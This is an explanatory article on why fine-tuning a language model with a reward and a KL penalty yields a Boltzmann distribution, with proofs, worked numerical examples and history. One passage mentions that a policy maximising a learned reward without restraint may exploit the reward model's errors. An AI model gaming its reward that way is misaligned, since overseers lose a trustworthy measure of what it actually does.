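# Why fine-tuning with a reward and a KL penalty leads to a Boltzmann distribution

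## What does the fine-tuning objective ask for, and what is a Boltzmann distribution?

Developers usually train generative models, such as language models, in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the patterns in a very large collection of text or images. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting it further so that its outputs suit some purpose.

One common form of fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning about choosing actions that earn a high score. The model generates outputs, a separate program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. They usually measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution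 differs from another. With this penalty, the problem has an exact solution in the form of a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists have used since the nineteenth century to describe how likely a system at a given temperature is to be in each of its possible states.

### Policies and rewards

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

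π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all complete responses, but there are too many responses to write it out. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of the method at OpenAI, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in some tasks, continuations of only 24 tokens. That allows nearly 10¹¹³ different continuations of a single prompt.

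In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy, π, is the model being trained, treated as a distribution over complete responses. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed and is usually a copy of the model at the start of training. From here on, the formulas deal with one prompt at a time, so they omit the prompt x.

The reward r(y) is a number for each complete response, and it can come from people's judgments or from an automatic check. Ziegler and colleagues used people's judgments. In early trials people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so the researchers showed them four responses at a time and asked which was best. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to score each response so that the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores, predicted the probability that people would choose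 it. An automatic check is simpler. For example, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) sets the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

A toy case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, with these reference probabilities and rewards:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
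| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 |

The expected reward of a policy, written E_π[r], is the average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. It is 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.55 for the reference model and 2 for a policy that always answers D.

Always answering D earns the highest possible average reward, 2, because any probability left on A, B or C lowers the average. Maximising reward alone therefore puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, or splits it in any way among responses that tie for the top. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that better rewards would not prevent it. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and D were the best response, the optimal model would still only ever produce D. That might be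 acceptable for some tasks, but not for writing stories or holding a conversation. Korbak and colleagues list tasks from translation to code generation in which researchers saw fluency and diversity fall under this kind of training.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the penalised objective

Two quantities describe what collapse destroys. The first is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

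H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

The sum is over all responses, and using natural logarithms gives the entropy in nats. The reference model in the example has an entropy of 1.14 nats. The maximum for four responses is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which occurs when all four are equally likely. The policy that always answers D has an entropy of zero.

Entropy takes no account of which responses are probable, only of how evenly the probability lies. KL divergence compares two distributions response by response:

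KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / p(y))

The KL divergence of π from the reference model p is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the log of the ratio of the response's probability under π to its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A policy that always answers D makes D twenty times as probable as it is under the reference model, so its KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3.00 nats.

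KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For a policy π and a fixed distribution p, KL(π‖p) is the reverse KL divergence and KL(p‖π) is the forward one. The forward divergence averages over responses drawn from p, so it penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to any response that p produces. It is infinite for the policy that always answers D, because that policy gives A, B and C zero probability. The reverse divergence for the same policy is 3.00 nats, but it is infinite if a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces. Fine-tuning uses the reverse divergence, which has the practical advantage that it can be estimated from the policy's own responses.

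The objective is then to choose the policy that maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β, the penalty strength, is a positive number that the developers set. (In actual training they average this expression over many prompts.) One can read β as a price, in units of reward per nat. Korbak and colleagues describe it in much the same way, as settling how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the original model. The table compares three policies at two prices.

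| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Each response equally often | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Always D | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.70 |

At β = 1, moving to D adds 1.45 in reward but incurs a penalty of 3.00, so it scores worse than doing nothing, and this remains true until β falls below about 0.48. The even split scores better than both extremes at β = 1, but it is only a guess at a compromise, and another policy may score higher.

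Expanding the logarithm shows what the penalty is made of:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[ln π_ref]

Subtracting the penalty thus rewards the policy both for entropy and for producing responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues describe the penalty as an entropy bonus and as a way to keep the policy among responses on which the reward model's scores can be trusted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the second reason as the standard one and explains that a policy that maximises a learned reward without restraint may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive.

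Training code often applies the penalty token by token. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. The code can therefore apply part of the penalty at each token, while the reward arrives only at the end of the response. Only the ratio of reward to β affects which policy is best, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In the style tasks, they instead adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. At 10 nats, the policy's responses are, in geometric mean, about 22,000 times as probable under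 the policy as under the reference model.

### Where developers use it

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training of current language models into three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The penalised objective appears in the last two. Preference training, which became famous with ChatGPT, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and its reference model is often the product of the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is newer and suits tasks such as mathematics and programming. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as sources of the reward, and notes that a KL penalty is often added. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian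 Lens* (2026) treats the two uses of the objective as one problem because they differ only in where the reward comes from.

The formula also applies to outputs other than text. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the outputs are images, the reward can be a learned score of image quality, and the optional penalty is mainly meant to preserve variety. The same objective would fit a model that generates candidate molecules, where the reward is a program's prediction of how well each molecule binds to a protein.

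### Energy, temperature and the Boltzmann distribution

In physics, each state of a system has an energy, and a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings moves among its states at random. Once it has reached equilibrium at temperature T, the probability of finding it in state i follows the Boltzmann distribution, also called the Gibbs distribution:

p_i = exp(−E_i / kT) / Z

Here E_i is the energy of state i, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the temperature T into units of energy. Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(−E_j / kT) over all states j. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum is easy to compute for two states but infeasible to compute term by term for 10¹¹³. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Dai and Du (2026), describes the partition function as often unknown and intractable. Z cancels in the ratio of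 two states' probabilities, so we can compare states without computing it.

The smallest example is an atom with two states, which the lecture page *Two-State System* works through. The lower state has energy 0 and the upper one has energy Δ. Then Z = 1 + exp(−Δ/kT), and the atom is in its lower state with probability 1/Z. When kT equals Δ, that probability is 0.73. It rises to 0.993 if the surroundings cool until kT is a fifth of Δ, and drops to 0.52 if they warm until kT is ten times Δ. Low temperature concentrates the probability on the lowest-energy state, while high temperature brings the two states closer to equally likely, though the upper state never becomes the more probable one.

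Williams (2018), in *Boltzmann Distribution and Partition Function*, derives the Boltzmann formula from a trade-off between energy and entropy. At a fixed temperature, the equilibrium distribution is the one with the lowest free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy. Low average energy favours the lowest-energy state, high entropy favours an even spread, and temperature determines how heavily entropy is weighted against energy. The fine-tuning objective has nearly the same form, with reward as negative energy and β as temperature. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the term E_π[ln π_ref] would be constant, and maximising the objective would be equivalent to minimising free energy.

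Real reference models are far from uniform, so the analogy needs a more general form of the Boltzmann distribution. Dai and Du write one in which the exponential factor multiplies a starting distribution, called the base measure. In physics, the number of states at an energy level plays a similar role, so a level with three states gets three times the weight it would have with one.

The policy that maximises the penalised objective is the reference model's distribution, reweighted by exp(reward/β).

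π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This π* is the target distribution, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) also describes it with the reward as negative energy and the reference model as the base measure. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) lists "softmax policy" and "Boltzmann policy" as its names in reinforcement learning.

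The β in fine-tuning acts as a temperature, although physicists often use β for the inverse temperature, 1/kT. It is also different from the temperature that users of language models can set when they generate text, which sharpens or flattens the probability distribution for each token.

Because of the base measure, the target distribution also approaches the reference model as β grows, whereas a physical system would approach an even spread as its temperature rises. As β shrinks towards zero, the target distribution approaches the policy that always answers D. At values in between, it can favour a response with a lower reward, unlike the two-state atom. At β = 1, B is still about 2.2 times as probable as D, because B is six times as probable in the reference model and D's extra point of reward raises its relative probability only by a factor of e, about 2.72.

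## Why is the best policy exactly a Boltzmann distribution?

The target distribution π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z scores higher on the penalised objective than any other policy. There are two short proofs. One uses calculus to find the policy at which shifting probability between responses no longer helps. The other needs only algebra and one inequality, and it also gives the exact amount by which any other policy falls short. For a single prompt, the objective is

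J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

### The proof by calculus

Suppose β = 1 and the policy in the four-response example starts as a copy of the reference model. Moving a little probability from A to D raises the expected reward by 2 per unit of probability moved. The penalty hardly changes at first, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the two distributions are identical, and a small step away from that minimum makes almost no difference. The penalty grows faster with each further step, until it grows as fast as the reward and moving any more probability would lower the objective. At the best policy, this balance holds for every pair of responses, since otherwise moving probability between some pair would still improve the objective.

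The derivative of J with respect to the probability of one response measures what a little more of that response is worth:

∂J/∂π(y) = r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β

At the optimum this marginal value must be the same for every response. Call the common value λ. It is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* sets out the remaining steps:

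1. Set the marginal value equal to λ and solve for the logarithm: ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − λ − β) / β.
2. Take the exponential of both sides: π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−(λ + β)/β).
3. The last factor is the same for every response. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it can only be 1/Z.

The result is the target distribution, with λ = β ln Z − β.

Setting the derivatives equal locates a maximum rather than a minimum because J is strictly concave. The terms in r and ln π_ref are linear in the policy's probabilities, and the remaining term, β times the entropy, is strictly concave. A blend of two different policies therefore always scores higher than the corresponding average of their scores, so two policies cannot tie for the top score, since their blend would score higher than both. The derivative also shows why the best policy gives some probability to every response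 the reference model can produce. As π(y) falls towards zero, −ln π(y) grows without limit, so moving a small enough amount of probability back to y always raises J.

### The proof by rearrangement

The reward r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is the target distribution before division by Z, so it equals Z π*(y). Taking Z out of the logarithm gives

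J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The policy appears only in the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof of that inequality rests on the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Applying it to the ratio π*(y)/π(y), and summing over the responses that π can produce, gives

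−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(y) ln(π*(y) / π(y)) ≤ Σ π(y) (π*(y)/π(y) − 1) = Σ π*(y) − 1 ≤ 0

Equality requires every ratio to be 1. The objective therefore has a single maximum, at π = π*, and its value there is β ln Z. Subtracting J(π) from this maximum leaves the gap identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the theorem this way. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the argument in two lines, and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states the gap identity as a separate lemma. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* emphasises that the argument needs only Gibbs' inequality, without derivatives or the theory of convex functions.

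The identity implies that maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from π*. Korbak and colleagues use this equivalence to recast this kind of training as an attempt to match a known distribution. The objective falls short of its maximum by β times the divergence, so a policy one nat from π* loses a full point when β = 1 but only a tenth of a point when β = 0.1. When β is small, a nearly maximal objective is therefore weak evidence that the policy resembles π*.

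### The four responses at β = 1

To calculate the target distribution, multiply each reference probability by exp(r), add up the products to get Z, and divide each product by Z.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.5000 | 0.239 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.8155 | 0.390 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.4077 | 0.195 |
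| D | 0.05 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.3695 | 0.177 |

The products add up to Z ≈ 2.093. A loses about half its probability, while D becomes 3.5 times as probable but is still the rarest of the four. B and C have the same reward, so B stays twice as probable as C. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that when correct answers all earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratios the base model gave them.

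The expected reward rises from 0.55 to about 0.94, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.20 nats. The objective is therefore about 0.738, which is also ln 2.093, as the proof requires. The gap identity then accounts for the other policies:

| Policy | Objective at β = 1 | KL from the target (nats) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 0.738 | 0 | 0.738 |
| Each response equally often | 0.689 | 0.050 | 0.738 |
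| Reference model | 0.550 | 0.188 | 0.738 |
| Always D | −0.996 | 1.734 | 0.738 |

For the reference model, the four terms of the divergence are 0.3692 for A, −0.0785 for B, −0.0392 for C and −0.0631 for D. They add up to 0.1884, which is exactly how far the reference model's score of 0.55 falls short of the maximum, 0.7384. (The sums use unrounded figures.)

The even split, which was only a guess at a compromise, turns out to be within 0.05 of the best possible score.

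### Why a logarithmic cost gives an exponential

At the optimum, a response with one more point of reward than another must also have a marginal penalty one point higher. The marginal penalty is β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant, so each extra point of reward raises the logarithm by 1/β and multiplies the ratio itself by exp(1/β). Because the ratio grows by the same factor with each point, it is an exponential function of reward. In the example, the ratio is 0.478 for a reward of 0, 1.299 for a reward of 1 and 3.531 for a reward of 2, increasing by a factor of e each time.

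The same reasoning covers a whole family of penalties, the f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference model's responses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) derives the optimum for this family:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

Here f′ is the derivative of f, (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f′, and λ is again a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reverse KL divergence corresponds to f(u) = u ln u. Its derivative is ln u + 1, and the inverse of that derivative is an exponential. Dai and Du note that within this family only u ln u leads to the exponential form, so other penalties reweight the reference model by other functions of the reward.

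The logarithm in the penalty follows from three assumptions about a decision-maker who incurs a penalty each time it narrows the possibilities. The penalty depends only on the probability p of what remains, the penalties for successive narrowings add up, and the penalty is larger when p is smaller. Only positive multiples of −ln p satisfy all three. Ortega and Braun (2012) give this derivation in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*.

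The example shows how KL divergences add up. Moving directly from the reference model to "always D" gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. Ruling out A first leaves half the probability and gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. D then has a tenth of the remaining probability, so ruling out B and C adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for the same total. This additivity also allows training code to compute the KL penalty token by token.

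Ortega and Braun also give a physical version of the argument. A single gas molecule moves freely in a box at constant temperature, and a piston confines it to a fraction p of the volume. This requires work of −kT ln p, so each halving of the volume takes the same work.

### The free-energy reading

Reversing the sign of the objective gives

−J(π) = E_π[−r] + β KL(π‖π_ref)

This is a free energy in which a divergence from the reference model replaces the usual entropy term, so that term is smallest at the reference model rather than at a uniform distribution. The minimum is −β ln Z, which matches the formula for equilibrium free energy in physics, −kT ln Z.

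Ortega and Braun describe the objective as a difference in free energy between the original behaviour and the new one. They interpret its maximum, β ln Z, as a certainty equivalent, which in economics is the sure payment worth as much as an uncertain prospect. In the example, the maximum is 0.738. If all four responses had that reward, the best policy would be the unchanged reference model, and the objective would again be 0.738. The certainty equivalent is always at least the reference model's expected reward (0.55 in the example), because leaving the model unchanged achieves that value, and at most the highest reward (2 in the example).

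"Energy" can refer to either of two quantities here, and they rank the responses differently. With the reference model as base measure, the energy of a response is −r(y). One can also absorb the reference probabilities into the exponential and use the plain Boltzmann formula, in which every response starts with equal weight. The full energy is then

E(y) = −r(y) − β ln π_ref(y)

Dividing by −β and taking the exponential gives back π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so the two descriptions define the same distribution. The numbers in the example are quite different, however:

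| Response | Energy relative to the reference model | Full energy at β = 1 | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.69 | 0.239 |
| B | −1 | 0.20 | 0.390 |
| C | −1 | 0.90 | 0.195 |
| D | −2 | 1.00 | 0.177 |

D has the lowest energy relative to the reference model because it has the highest reward. But it also has the highest full energy, because the reference model produces it so rarely. The full energy alone determines the order of the target probabilities, so B, which has the lowest full energy, is the most probable.

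Dai and Du call the version with a separate base measure a residual energy-based model. They note that it can represent the same distributions as the plain version and is more convenient when a good starting distribution is available, as it is in fine-tuning.

The full energy depends on the temperature β, whereas in the usual physical setting the energies of the states stay fixed as the temperature changes. As β grows, the term −β ln π_ref(y) grows in proportion, so its influence on the distribution doesn't fade, but the reward's influence does. The target distribution therefore returns to the reference model.

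### A test for the optimum

Subtracting each response's own share of the penalty from its reward gives the adjusted reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The objective J is the average of R over the policy's responses. Under the target distribution, R equals β ln Z for every response, so J equals β ln Z too. In the example, the four values of R are 0 + 0.738, 1 − 0.262, 1 − 0.262 and 2 − 1.262, which all equal 0.738. Conversely, if R has the same value c for every response, then π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − c)/β). These probabilities add up to one only if c = β ln Z, so π must be the target distribution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives constant R, with a separate constant for each prompt, as an equivalent condition for the best policy.

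The adjusted reward also shows which way a policy is wrong. Substituting the formula for π* gives

R(y) = β ln Z + β ln(π*(y) / π(y))

so a response with an adjusted reward above β ln Z is rarer than it should be, and one with an adjusted reward below it is too common. When each response is equally likely, the adjusted rewards are 0.69 for A, 1.18 for B, 0.49 for C and 0.39 for D. Compared with 0.738, this means that the even split produces B too rarely and the other three too often, although D has the highest reward.

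One can apply the test without knowing Z by sampling several responses to the same prompt and checking whether their adjusted rewards agree. Disagreement proves that the policy is not optimal, but agreement is only partial evidence that it is, since responses outside the sample may have different adjusted rewards.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) turns the test into a training loss. For a group of responses to one prompt, the loss is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β), minus the average of R, where R is the adjusted reward. It is zero when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal and positive otherwise. If the averages are taken over the policy's entire distribution instead of a sample, the loss equals the gap J(π*) − J(π) exactly. For the reference model, the log-ratio is zero, so the adjusted rewards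 are the rewards themselves. With β = 1, the average of exp(R) is 2.093, its logarithm is 0.738, and subtracting the average reward of 0.55 leaves 0.188, as before.

Solving the constancy condition for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Rafailov and colleagues use this equation to express a reward in terms of its optimal policy, which lets them train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Conversely, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that any policy π that can produce the same responses as the reference model is optimal for the reward β ln(π/π_ref). At β = 1, the even split would be the best policy if the rewards of A, B, C and D were −0.69, −0.18, 0.51 and 1.61. Any policy with the same possible responses as the reference model can therefore be written as a Boltzmann distribution relative to it. The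 theorem is informative because it identifies which of these distributions is optimal for the reward in use.

### When the theorem holds

The formula defines a distribution only if the partition function Z is finite. Z is always finite when there are finitely many responses, such as when the developers cap the response length. If there are infinitely many, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes that it is enough for the reward to have an upper limit. For example, if correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, Z is at most exp(1/β). A reward with no upper limit can make Z infinite.

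The target distribution gives zero probability to any response that the reference model never produces, because zero times an exponential is zero, however high the reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, observe that a target of this form can only preserve or reweight the modes (distinct clusters of probable outputs) already present in its reference model.

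Language models usually give every token at least some probability, so extremely small probabilities are more of a concern than exact zeros. Suppose that a correct answer has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and earns a reward of 1, that no response earns less than 0, and that β = 0.1. The exponential factor multiplies the answer's weight by about 22,000, but its probability under the optimal policy is still below 10⁻⁴⁵, so in practice it will never be sampled.

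The reward must stay fixed while the policy changes, because both proofs treat r(y), and therefore Z, as independent of π. If developers retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs, the target distribution changes too.

The maximum is also over all possible distributions. Rafailov and colleagues assume a general non-parametric policy class, meaning that the policy can set the probability of each response freely. The full objective is an average over many prompts, and because the policy can choose a separate distribution for each one, it maximises the average by maximising every term.

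A neural network has a fixed number of adjustable parameters and cannot represent every distribution. The gap identity still applies, because it holds for each policy. The best policy a network can represent is therefore the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from π*. Suppose a network could not distinguish B from D and had to give them equal probability. Its best policy would give 0.274 to each, 0.249 to A and 0.203 to C. This policy's divergence from π* would be 0.043 nats, and it would score 0.696, compared with 0.738 for π*.

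None of these conditions involves a training method. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* states that the Boltzmann form comes from the objective, not from the training algorithm.

### Changes to the reward that make no difference

Adding the same constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. It multiplies each term π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and their sum Z by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels when we divide by Z. If all four responses in the example earned 5 extra points, Z would rise from 2.093 to about 311 and the maximum of the objective from 0.738 to 5.738, but the target probabilities would stay the same. The constant can differ between prompts.

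This matters for rewards learned from human choices. People's choices between responses give information only about differences in reward, so the overall level for each prompt is undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. The undetermined level therefore does not affect the optimal policy under this objective. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extends the result about optimal policies to other f-divergence penalties.

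Multiplying the reward by a constant does change the best policy, because the policy depends on the ratio of reward to β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the penalty coefficient by the scale of the reward and uses only this ratio in its notation. If developers rescale rewards separately for each prompt, for example so that the rewards have the same spread on every prompt, they also set a different effective temperature for each prompt, even though β stays the same.

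## Where did the result come from, and is it Bayesian inference?

The formula for the target distribution is much older than language models. Physicists, probabilists and control theorists each derived it for their own problems, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* concludes that researchers working on fine-tuning largely rediscovered it. The Bayesian interpretation came to fine-tuning from control theory, and people dispute it more than they dispute the formula.

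### Physics and probability

In 1902 J. Willard Gibbs proved that the Boltzmann distribution minimises free energy, a result mathematicians call the Gibbs variational principle. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes turned it into a rule of reasoning, which says that someone who knows only a system's average energy should adopt the highest-entropy distribution with that average. This distribution is again an exponential of the energy. Dai and Du extend the rule to a base measure by minimising the divergence from that measure instead of maximising entropy.

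The target distribution therefore also solves a problem with no penalty term, that of minimizing the KL divergence from the reference model at a fixed average reward. In the four-response example, the target at β = 1 earns an average reward of 0.94 with a divergence of 0.20 nats, the smallest possible for that average. A policy that uses the reference model 73% of the time and answers D the other 27% earns the same average, but its divergence is 0.33 nats.

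In the 1970s, Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved a general version of the principle while studying the probabilities of rare events. Their result, applied to fine-tuning, gives β ln Z, the maximum already derived for the penalised objective.

### Control theory

Control theorists look for the way to steer a system that minimizes a cost function. In 2005 Hilbert Kappen studied noisy systems in which the controls push in the same directions as the noise and the cost of a push grows with its square. For these systems, one can find the best control by simulating the system without control and averaging the exponential of minus the cost over the simulated paths. The method is called "path integral" control after similar sums in physics.

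*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses the KL divergence as the cost of control. Each system has passive dynamics, the probabilities with which it moves between states if left alone. A controller can change these probabilities, and the cost of doing so is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones. In Todorov's simplest example, the passive dynamics are a fair coin, and the cost is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best biased coin still lands heads with probability 0.27, because making heads any rarer would increase the KL divergence by more than it reduced the expected cost of heads. This is the four-response calculation with two outcomes and β = 1.

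Todorov's main contribution was to show that, for sequences of choices, the exponential of minus the expected future cost obeys a linear equation, which a computer can solve without searching over actions. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, this method found the shortest path lengths about five times as fast as the standard method, dynamic programming. Writing a response token by token is the same kind of problem, with the reference model as the passive dynamics.

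Theodorou and Todorov connected the two lines of work in *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities*. Kappen's squared cost, added up along a path, is a multiple of the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled paths, so the same inequality gives both results. In *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, Rahme and Adams (2019) gave each whole path an energy equal to minus its total reward. The resulting policy depends on how many ways there are to succeed. In their example, one opening move leads to two top-scoring endings and another leads to only one. At low temperature, the policy picks the move with two such endings two-thirds of the time, whereas a policy based only on the expected reward of each move would choose evenly between them.

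Relative entropy policy search, which Jan Peters and colleagues introduced in 2010, maximises reward while capping the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the old. This also leads to the exponential form, with the Lagrange multiplier for the cap in place of β. Brian Ziebart's work from the same year covers the case of a uniform reference distribution. Control as inference, which Sergey Levine surveyed in 2018, supplied a probabilistic interpretation. It adds a yes-or-no variable for whether behaviour is optimal, makes "yes" exponentially more probable as the reward rises, and infers the behaviour assuming the answer is yes.

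### From melodies to chatbots

In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues used the penalised objective to fine-tune networks that generated melodies and molecules. They called the method conservative fine-tuning, and in 2019 they applied it to dialogue. That same year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the method with human judgments of text. In 2021 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first writing down an exponential target distribution and then training a model towards it using the forward KL divergence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* credits Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) with the standard recipe for learning from human feedback, and Rafailov and colleagues with turning the formula into a training method.

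### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. To get its posterior probability, you multiply the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescale so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one. Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning in these terms, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the target distribution as the posterior.

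The evidence is the assumption that the response is optimal, an event usually written O = 1. Its probability given response y is exp(r(y)/β). A probability cannot exceed one, so we first subtract the highest reward from all the rewards, which leaves the target unchanged. At β = 1, the example becomes:

| Response | Prior | Shifted reward | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.239 |
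| B | 0.30 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.390 |
| C | 0.15 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.195 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.177 |

The products of prior and likelihood add up to 0.283, which is the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing each product by this sum gives the target probabilities found earlier.

Training corresponds to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. The statistician searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the posterior. This is done by maximising the evidence lower bound, a quantity that can never exceed the log-probability of the evidence. With shifted rewards, the bound is the penalised objective divided by β. In the example, the log-probability of the evidence is ln 0.283, or −1.262, and the reference model's bound is −1.45, which gives the gap of 0.188 found earlier. *Agentic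 Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof of the fine-tuning result is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to divide fine-tuning into two problems. The first, modelling, is choosing the distribution the finished model should have. The second, inference, is finding a practical way to sample from that distribution or something close to it.

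The exponential of a reward is only one possible model. If a dialogue system must never swear, developers can give every response that contains a swear word zero probability and leave the rest in their original proportions. For inference, they can either train a network towards the target or leave the original network unchanged and alter how they generate text from it, for example by discarding unacceptable responses and trying again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* uses the second approach to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose internal parameters are inaccessible.

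The division helps to diagnose failures. A fine-tuned model may behave badly because the developers chose the wrong target or because training never got close to the right one. These problems need different remedies, since better optimisation can make the first one worse. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the average reward after subtracting the penalty combines reward and KL divergence, which researchers usually plot against each other. By the gap identity, this average also tracks how close training has come to a fixed target.

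*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* approximates the same target in a different way. It uses ordinary supervised training on sampled responses, with each response weighted by exp(r/β), which minimises the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse one. In experiments on Qwen3 models with matched budgets, this performed about as well as standard methods.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong description?

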